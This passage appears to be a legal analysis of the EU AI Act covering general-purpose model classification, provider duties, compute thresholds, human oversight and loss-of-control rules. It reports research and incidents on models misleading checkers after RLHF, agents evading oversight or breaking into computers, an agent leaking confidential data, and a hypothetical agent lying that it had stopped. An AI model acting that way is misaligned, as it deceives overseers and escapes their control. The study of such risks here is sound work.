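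An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promoted the excluded use. The provider would have to describe the limits on use clearly and concretely in all its materials. For instance, a company could not forbid recruitment uses in its terms while its website showed a personnel manager using the system to compare CVs.

This is still a proposal. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note, reports that the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission has promised to adopt them by the end of 2026. Like the draft, the final version will not bind the courts, though market surveillance authorities will probably use it as their starting point.

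*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups objected strongly before the consultation closed in July. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants the Commission to give weight to usage policies and contracts, and to publish examples of adequate exclusions. It also argues that providers often cannot see what their customers do, so a customer who chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it.

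Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that this misrepresents paragraph 12. He points out that capability alone does not make a system high-risk under that paragraph, because a provider can stay out of the category by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. He does not accept that providers cannot set limits, since they already train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

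Dantas is right that the category would survive, but the wording of the Act gives BSA a good argument that neither side emphasizes. Article 25(1)(c) covers people who turn a general-purpose system that "has not been classified as high-risk" into one that is, so lawmakers evidently expected some general-purpose systems not to be high-risk. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider *specifies*, and a provider that says nothing about recruitment has not obviously specified it. The Commission's reading is convincing where the provider promotes a high-risk use, but much less so where the provider is silent.

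The paragraph may also have less effect than either side expects. Under it, providers should describe limits consistently, but it does not expressly require them to block anything. A large provider could remove every recruitment example from its website, exclude all Annex III uses in plain language and keep selling the same assistant, leaving its customers with the burden of compliance.

### When a user becomes the provider

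Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition matters most for general-purpose systems because changing a system's purpose may require no technical work.

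Suppose the insurer in Lyon pastes 80 CVs into the Californian company's assistant and asks for a ranking. If the Californian company has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the insurer has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns of the same outcome for firms that use off-the-shelf tools for high-risk purposes or build an agent to sift CVs.

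If the Californian company instead advertises its assistant for any office task and excludes nothing, the assistant is already high-risk under paragraph 12, so Article 25(1)(c) does not apply and the insurer remains a deployer. The insurer's duties depend on the Californian company's sales material, even though the insurer does the same thing in both cases.

A provider has far more to do than a deployer. A deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and inform the applicants. A provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment, and declare conformity. An insurer that has never been able to inspect the model can hardly do all of this.

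According to Legal 500, the Omnibus amended Article 25 to specify the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider owes the new one, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The 2024 version did not require help from an original provider that had clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system, so the insurer should secure that help by contract before it uses the system to rank anyone. It could also buy a recruitment product whose provider has accepted the high-risk duties.

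Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that retrains someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Polish software house can therefore adapt a large model to tutoring without taking on Chapter V duties.

### When a model has systemic risk

Chapter V applies to the model however its customers use it. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have some exemptions. Additional duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models.

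A general-purpose model belongs to this group if it has **high-impact capabilities**, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as models improve, and it would be hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet. Under Article 51(2), a model is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer uses to calculate the model's parameters.

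A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For most language models, the total is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's published figure and is almost four times the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³. Developers of the leading models of 2026 seldom publish such figures, but their flagship language models very likely all exceed the threshold.

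The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that the model turned out far weaker than competing models despite the enormous amount of compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

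The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the size of the model and its data, its test performance, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

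**The Code of Practice** explains how providers can meet these duties. It has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk. The last chapter specifies four risks that they must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: the model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
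- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. Their duty to assess the risk of harmful manipulation complements the ban in Article 5(1)(a), because the model's provider must consider effects on an election even if no individual voter suffers significant harm.

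The safety and security chapter also covers how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a provider must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

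The Code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. According to the European Parliament's research service, only harmonised standards have that effect, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### One assistant in four uses

Suppose the Californian company's model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the insurer uses the assistant built on it for three tasks. Suppose also that the assistant's provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses other than those shown in the table. The table shows how each task and the model are classified, with the lift from the earlier example for comparison.

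| Object | Classification | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | Not high-risk | Provider: disclose that users are dealing with AI and mark generated text for machines to detect | 2 August 2026; marking from 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk under Annex III | Provider: risk management, documentation, conformity assessment, registration. Deployer: competent oversight, information for applicants | 2 December 2027 |
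| Inferring employees' emotions from their voices | Prohibited, or high-risk if the medical or safety exception applies | No use outside the exception. Within it, high-risk duties and notice to employees | Ban: 2 February 2025. Notice: 2 August 2026. High-risk duties: 2 December 2027 |
| The underlying model | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider: documentation, copyright policy, training summary, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
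| Stopping a lift when a door jams | High-risk under Annex I | High-risk duties, alongside lift safety law | 2 August 2028 |

**Drafting emails.** Article 50 sets the transparency duties. If the assistant only corrects spelling, the provider need not mark the text as AI-generated. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's article on the Commission's November 2026 transparency guidelines, stresses that a label does not make unlawful content lawful.

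Under paragraph 12, if the provider had not excluded any uses, the whole assistant would be high-risk. Read literally, this would make a company that used it only for emails the deployer of a high-risk system. Requiring trained overseers for routine emails would be absurd. The Commission could avoid this by stating in the final guidelines that deployers' duties depend on how they use the system.

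Until December 2027, the insurer has no high-risk duties under the Act, but the Act's bans already apply, as do laws on data protection and discrimination. If its ranking draws on unrelated private behaviour, the insurer may breach the ban on social scoring.

**Inferring emotions.** High-risk classification covers the same biometric inferences as the ban, but in any setting. The Commission gives the example of a system that judges customers' satisfaction from their voices, even if it only produces statistics. It says that text-based companion chatbots are not specifically listed as high-risk, but that companion chatbots that read emotions from voice or video calls may be. An employer that searches employees' emails for resentment avoids both the ban and the high-risk category for emotion recognition, because the text of an email is not biometric data. The system may still be high-risk, because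 Annex III separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

The high-risk dates were originally 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The new dates are fixed, according to Legal 500, and will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

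Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption helps the maker of a stable credit-scoring program more than the provider of an assistant that receives a new model every few months.

### Are purpose and compute good measures of danger?

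Critics can fairly say that both measures are indirect. The provider describes a system's purpose, and that description may have little to do with what customers do with the system or what an agent does on its own. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It doesn't show what the model learned or what tools somebody later connects to it.

The best test case is ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that the Act hardly regulates it. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines, but it might also help somebody design a more dangerous pathogen. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions, with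 up to 98 billion, are available only through the developer's filtered service.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They estimated what is plausible but did not test whether anyone could use ESM3 this way. They acknowledge that other researchers consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the risk.

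Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and it is doubtful that ESM3 is one. It performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins. Recital 98 favours including ESM3, since the recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest excluding it. Their indicative test requires both more than 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's reason is that a model can do a wide range of things with language, and it gives models of weather and physical systems as examples that fall outside the category.

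ESM3 is also below the threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues report that its training took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which is very unlikely to be right. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, the formula above gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The published figure fits the version with 98 billion parameters, if it was trained on the data two or three times over.

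The correction widens the gap. The publicly downloadable version probably fails the Commission's compute test for general-purpose models as well as its language test, so broadening the definition of "language" would not bring it into scope. Classification by purpose does not cover it either, because protein design is not one of the uses listed in Annex III.

A defender of the Act can reply that compute is only a first filter. A company can calculate it in advance and an authority can check it, while tests of dangerous abilities are disputed and come late. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops and designate models below it. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The arrangement is reasonable for language models, since the most capable ones have generally needed a great deal of compute.

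The reply does not work for ESM3, because the power to designate covers only general-purpose models. The Commission could revise its guidelines, which are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, but a court might not accept that a protein model has "significant generality". A more reliable solution would be for lawmakers to let the Commission directly designate specialised models with dangerous capabilities, regardless of their compute or generality.

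Purpose is easier to defend than capability as a basis for classification. A model's ability to rank can harm people when it is used to reject job applicants, but it is harmless when used to sort a shopping list. If capability alone made a system high-risk, every good assistant would need a conformity assessment before anyone could draft an email with it. But classification by purpose depends on somebody having intended the use. When the scheduling agent chooses 12 applicants to fill its calendar, the other 68 lose their chance of an interview, even though the provider may have described a calendar tool and the manager may have wanted nothing more.

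## What can human oversight do when the system outperforms its overseers?

People can limit what a more capable system is allowed to do, stop it, and catch errors that show up in its results. They are much worse at judging whether an answer is right when the system knows more than they do. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make all of this possible, with no exception for systems that are too fast or too capable to oversee. A provider therefore may not market a system for high-risk use if nobody can oversee it effectively. Effective oversight is hard to prove, because a reviewer who approves everything unread can leave the same records as one who has checked everything.

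### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, marks no part of the article as changed by the Omnibus.

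The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In recruitment, a built-in measure might stop the system from sending a rejection until a person approves it. The provider might also instruct deployers to have a second recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications.

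Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

| Ability | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the system handles foreign diplomas badly, and notices when it rejects all of them |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen asks for her own view before it shows the ranking |
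| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can invite the applicant whom the system ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt it without leaving half the applicants with the wrong email |

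The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The requirement on automation bias is especially modest, since overseers must be able to stay aware of the bias but need not overcome it. But Article 14(1) still requires effective oversight, so a warning that everyone dismisses should not be enough.

The two-person check in Article 14(5), described earlier for police face recognition, also binds private deployers. Suppose a football stadium uses face recognition to find banned supporters, and data protection law allows it. The stadium may not turn anyone away based on the system's identification until two competent people have separately verified it. If the second steward simply agrees after seeing the first one's conclusion, the verification is hardly separate. Under Article 12(3), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the system must be able to log who verified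 the result.

Union or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the check, although a false match can have far worse consequences at a police station than at a turnstile.

### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. For example, a junior recruiter lacks authority if they need a director's signature to depart from the system's ranking, and even an experienced recruiter lacks support if they have only 20 seconds to review each application.

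The duty in Article 26(2) goes further than the general rule on AI literacy in Article 4. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced Article 4's duty to ensure that staff are sufficiently AI-literate with a duty to take measures that support their learning. They did not change Article 26(2), so a deployer can't rely on a general introductory course if its overseers still don't understand the particular system.

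The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and retain the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

The Act seems to require deployers to implement the oversight measures their provider specifies, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, argues that it does not. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe those measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take steps to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". The paper's criticism is fairer about the content of the duty, because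 a deployer given vague instructions has only a vague duty.

According to the same analysis, anyone who builds a system on someone else's model may know too little about the model to design good oversight. Suppose the Polish software house adds exam grading to its tutoring app, which makes the app high-risk. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the Californian company specifies the information and technical access the software house needs. This helps, but a small customer has little bargaining power, and even the model's developer may be unable to explain why the model gave one essay a lower mark than another.

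### Where the duty stops

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and, like the other high-risk rules, will not apply before December 2027. It does not require an overseer for an assistant that drafts emails or for a general-purpose model as such. Providers of the most capable models must consider whether a model could evade human oversight, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds little concrete guidance in the Code of Practice on how to keep agents under oversight.

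Until Article 14 applies, other laws provide for some human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance, entitles people to human intervention when a company relies on a contract or their consent to make a significant automated decision about them.

Providers preparing for 2027 also lack detailed rules. The European Commission intends to publish separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text of the Act.

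**Adding a reviewer does not make a prohibited practice lawful.** The travel company in Porto would still breach point (f) if a manager listened to every call that its assistant flagged as irritated, because the assistant would be inferring employees' emotions. Human involvement matters only where a ban provides for it, as the crime prediction ban does with its exception for human assessments. The court authorisation that police need for live face recognition is also a condition written into the ban.

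The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) covers a score only if it plays a sufficiently important role in how someone is treated. A score may therefore fall outside the ban if a landlord decides on other grounds and would have made the same decision without it. Merely signing off on the system's ranking does not take the score outside the ban.

### What Article 14 takes for granted

*Regulating AI Agents* objects that Article 14(4) presupposes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Both assumptions are realistic for software that recommends one decision and waits, but less so for an agent.

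Suppose the insurer in Lyon gives a recruitment agent 4,000 applications one evening. The agent reads them, writes to referees, refines its criteria, rejects most applicants and books interviews with the rest by morning.

The agent works for hours without a clear decision point. Overnight it learns that referees reply more slowly about applicants with career gaps, and it begins to rank those applicants lower. Each adjustment looks reasonable in the log, but by morning hardly anyone who took parental leave is still on the list.

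*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural problem. Having a human approve every step would remove the reason for using an agent, but reviewing the overall pattern may come too late to prevent the harm. For example, an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence can decline many low-priority requests for good reasons and still leave a student without supervision.

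**The agent produces more than people can read.** If it writes only 600 words of reasoning about each application, the log contains 2.4 million words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 167 hours to read it, more than four working weeks. Ten recruiters could do it in two or three days, but the insurer would have saved little by using the agent.

Speed also makes a stop button less effective. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and an agent's actions can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. The paper mentions a start-up's agent that in 2025 disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Stopping the agent after the first message would not have undone the disclosure.

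This problem is partly solvable because not every action needs to happen at full speed. The insurer's agent can read and rank all night but hold its rejections until a person releases them. The provider has to identify which actions are irreversible and make the agent wait before taking them.

**The overseer cannot judge the work.** Overseers can switch off an agent without understanding its reasoning, but they need some grounds for deciding when to do so.

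Checking a system's work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A grid operator may be unable to devise a switching plan as good as an agent's, but can run the agent's plan through a trusted simulator to see whether any line would overload. Recruitment has no such test, because the insurer eventually learns how the people it hired performed but never how the people it rejected would have done. The agent's fluent explanation of a rejection may convince the recruiter without helping them tell whether it is true. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, participants could hardly tell when a conversation partner was giving them false information.

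An agent may also make oversight harder by evading it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that language models learn from text containing many examples of people, organisations and AI systems evading oversight, and that an agent might reproduce this behaviour. It concludes that Article 14 requires the form of oversight to be determined case by case while an agent is running, and that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents can do this. That reading goes further than Article 14, which requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context but does not require a new decision about each action. A provider could start with fixed rules, such as letting the agent read freely but requiring approval before it contacts anyone.

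### How well people catch a system's mistakes

Experiments give good reason to doubt that a competent person will notice when a system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 25%, and very experienced radiologists 45%.

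Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. They were reading images in an experiment and might have been more careful when treating patients. But they had far more time and expertise for each case than most people who will oversee a recruitment agent.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested human oversight in two areas that the Act treats as high-risk. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, although the participants' own prejudices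 still affected those decisions.

This is a serious result for Article 14, whose purpose includes protecting fundamental rights. A recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across hundreds of them. But somebody who compared the system's results for men and women could have found what the individual reviewers missed, so the experiment does not show that oversight of discrimination is impossible.

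Even a conscientious overseer can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the system. When the system was better, people presumably overrode good answers as well as bad ones.

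An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one disastrous error may well be worth having, so a defender of Article 14 can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A provider relying on this defence would have to show that the overseer does catch rare and serious errors, and the mammography results are not encouraging.

### Can a weaker checker supervise a stronger system?

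The problem may grow with training, because developers often reward models for answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing the checkers but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks, although nobody had trained the model to deceive them. More time would probably have helped the checkers, but someone overseeing a fast agent doesn't have that time.

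Better procedures can help a less capable overseer check a system's answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models improved from 48% to 76% as judges. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the text, and every question had a known answer, whereas an overseer deciding whether an applicant deserves an interview has neither advantage.

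*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, is less encouraging. It measured how language models of different strengths performed in four games in which one model tries to deceive another. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. In an ordinary chess match, a player with that advantage should take about 91% of the points. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, but only 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding a hidden vulnerability in code, and 9.4% for a war game.

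These estimates come from simplified games in which the stronger model is always an opponent. Most recruitment agents are not working against their overseers, and an agent's mistakes may be easier to find than a deliberately hidden flaw. Still, results differ so much between the games that a method's success in one task is poor evidence that it will work in another. A provider should therefore test oversight in the use for which it sells the system.

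### Which kind of oversight satisfies the Act?

Baum and colleagues propose that overseers do much of their work before and after the agent acts. The deployer would first give the agent a structured set of rules, values and limits, including when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards the deployer would compare the agent's actions with these instructions and revise the instructions. The insurer might tell its agent that career gaps are irrelevant, forbid it to change the selection criteria, and require it to stop if the shortlist differs sharply from the applicant pool.

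The proposal also helps identify who is responsible for a failure. If the insurer wrote incomplete instructions or never inspected the results, it is at fault as deployer. If the system could not turn clear instructions into limits on the agent, or the agent did not follow them, the provider's design is at fault. This division fits Articles 14 and 26 well.

Baum and colleagues' approach has two weaknesses. They match it to the abilities to understand, interpret, override and stop a system, but not to the ability to remain aware of automation bias. Someone who reads an agent's weekly summary can come to trust it uncritically, as a radiologist can with a system's suggestion. They also limit their account of responsibility to a single person who supervises agents, and leave organisations for later work. Most deployers of high-risk systems are organisations, where the person who writes the instructions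 may never see the logs.

Article 14 supports moving much, but not all, of the work of oversight to design and later inspection. It requires providers to design systems for oversight and to adapt the measures to each system's autonomy, but people must also be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", override them "in any particular situation" and stop them. Baum and colleagues accept this and treat advance instructions as an addition to live intervention.

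An automated monitor cannot satisfy Article 14 by replacing the human overseer, even though only software can read 2.4 million words overnight. Article 14(1) requires oversight by natural persons, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign it to them. A monitor can still help them oversee the system effectively, for example by picking out the 40 decisions that most need a recruiter's attention.

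The monitor may then need oversight too. The Commission would assess connected AI components together, so a monitor that selects which rejections a human sees could well count as part of the high-risk system. The recruiter should therefore also review some decisions that the monitor did not select, especially if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and may miss the same errors.

The strictest position is that a system nobody can effectively oversee fails Article 14, and its provider may not sell it for high-risk use. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. They think current agents probably do not meet their conditions for oversight. If such oversight is necessary, they think companies should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet those conditions.

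A provider must ensure human oversight even though Article 14 includes the qualifiers "appropriate and proportionate" and "technically feasible". The first qualifies the list of abilities in Article 14(4), and the second qualifies only the measures built into the system. If a provider cannot build in a measure, Article 14(3) lets it rely on measures that the deployer carries out, but it must have at least one of the two. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the oversight requirement, and Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to believe falls short.

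The text therefore supports the strict position as an outer limit. Article 14 requires the overseer to understand enough to recognise when something is wrong, and to have enough control to act on it. It does not require the overseer to do the task as well as the system, so a system that outperforms people may still be lawful in high-risk uses. The word "effectively" leaves room for dispute about how often an overseer may fail.

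The insurer's agent could probably meet the requirement with some changes. The provider would give it access only to relevant information, prevent it from altering the criteria, and make it hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it. The recruiters would judge a random sample of applications before seeing the agent's ranking, and someone would compare the results for different groups of applicants. Occasionally, the insurer would insert a test application that the agent had been made to misjudge, to see whether the recruiters noticed. If they caught most of these errors, the provider and the insurer would have evidence that the oversight works. If they caught one in five, as the inexperienced radiologists did, adding a second approval button would not make the oversight effective.

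## Does the Act forbid a system that people cannot control?

No, none of the ten bans in Article 5 depends on how capable a system is or whether anyone can direct it or switch it off. The Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk that people lose control of them, and it allows the Commission to order a dangerous model off the market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether even these rules applied.

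The articles of the Act do not name loss of control. Recital 110 comes closest. Its list of possible systemic risks includes unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital imposes no duties, but a Commission statement issued two days before enforcement began in August 2026 named loss of control among the large-scale harms developers must address, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

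### Could an existing ban apply anyway?

The ban on deceptive techniques in point (a) is the most likely to apply, because a system that evades control may well lie to the people in charge of it. Suppose the Californian company sells an agent that manages the cooling in a chemical warehouse. An engineer tells the agent to stop. It keeps working but replies that it has stopped, so she goes home.

The agent has deceived her, and she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made. But point (a) also requires that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, and an agent that keeps the warehouse at the right temperature harms nobody. If the agent was reasonably likely to cause a fire, every condition might be met, and the company would need to show that it had taken adequate precautions.

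Even then, the breach would lie in the deception and its consequences. An agent that openly ignored the engineer's command would be just as uncontrollable, but point (a) would not apply because the agent would not have deceived or manipulated anyone. Nor would it apply to an agent that broke into a computer by exploiting a software fault. The owner may suffer a serious loss, but the agent would not have distorted anyone's decision.

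Point (b) does not apply either, for the same reason. The other bans cover specific activities, such as scoring people or generating sexual images, so an agent beyond human control would breach them only if it did one of those things.

The stop function in Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to requiring that people can control a system. This provision applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027.

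### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 does not mention loss of control, but it covers it through the duties for models with systemic risk described earlier: evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security. Adversarial testing can include giving the model opportunities to evade supervision. The risks to mitigate include those that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Securing the model usually means protecting it from theft, but it can also include preventing it from escaping.

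Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate the risk, but it sets no level of risk above which the provider must keep the model off the market.

The duty to report serious incidents also has a gap. Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that enters another company's network and leaves without damaging anything may not have caused any of these.

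### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The Code's safety and security chapter goes further on both points. It explains that loss of control may arise from a model's misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in its goals, or attempts to gain power. Providers look at three things:

- **Capabilities**, such as working autonomously for long periods, automating AI research or evading human oversight.
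- **Propensities**, meaning what the model tends to do. A model may be able to disable its monitoring software but never try.
- **Circumstances of use**, such as the tools it can reach and how closely people supervise it.

A provider has to define measurable risk tiers for loss of control. The tiers must be based at least on capabilities and include one that the model has not yet reached. The Californian company might define one tier as the ability to complete a week of engineering work unsupervised, and a higher one as the ability to defeat the company's own monitoring in tests. It then has to explain which tier is acceptable with which safeguards, and leave a safety margin because tests can miss things. Qualified outside evaluators must normally also test the model.

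If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it, and then assess the risk again before proceeding. This commitment covers further development and use as well as release, so it is the closest thing in the Union's rules to a ban on uncontrollable models.

However, the provider chooses the tiers. The AI Office can criticise a lenient choice, but the Code sets no common limit, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. A defender of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows where a common limit should be, and that making each company justify its own limit in writing gives the AI Office something to challenge.

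The Code also fills the gap in incident reporting. Signatories must make an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one where the model copies its own parameters to an outside computer. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

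### What the Commission can order

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with the request can face a fine.

The Commission can require mitigation only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. It can demand access to the model and its source code for that evaluation, but its capacity to use this power is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The article requires no such finding before the Commission restricts or recalls a model, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect strong evidence for the most drastic measure in the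 article.

| | Ban in Article 5 | Measure under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Who decides | Lawmakers, in advance and for everyone | The Commission, one provider at a time |
| Takes effect | Without any prior order | After a request to the provider |
| Evidence | The conditions of the ban | Necessity, plus an evaluation where the Commission wants mitigation |
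| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

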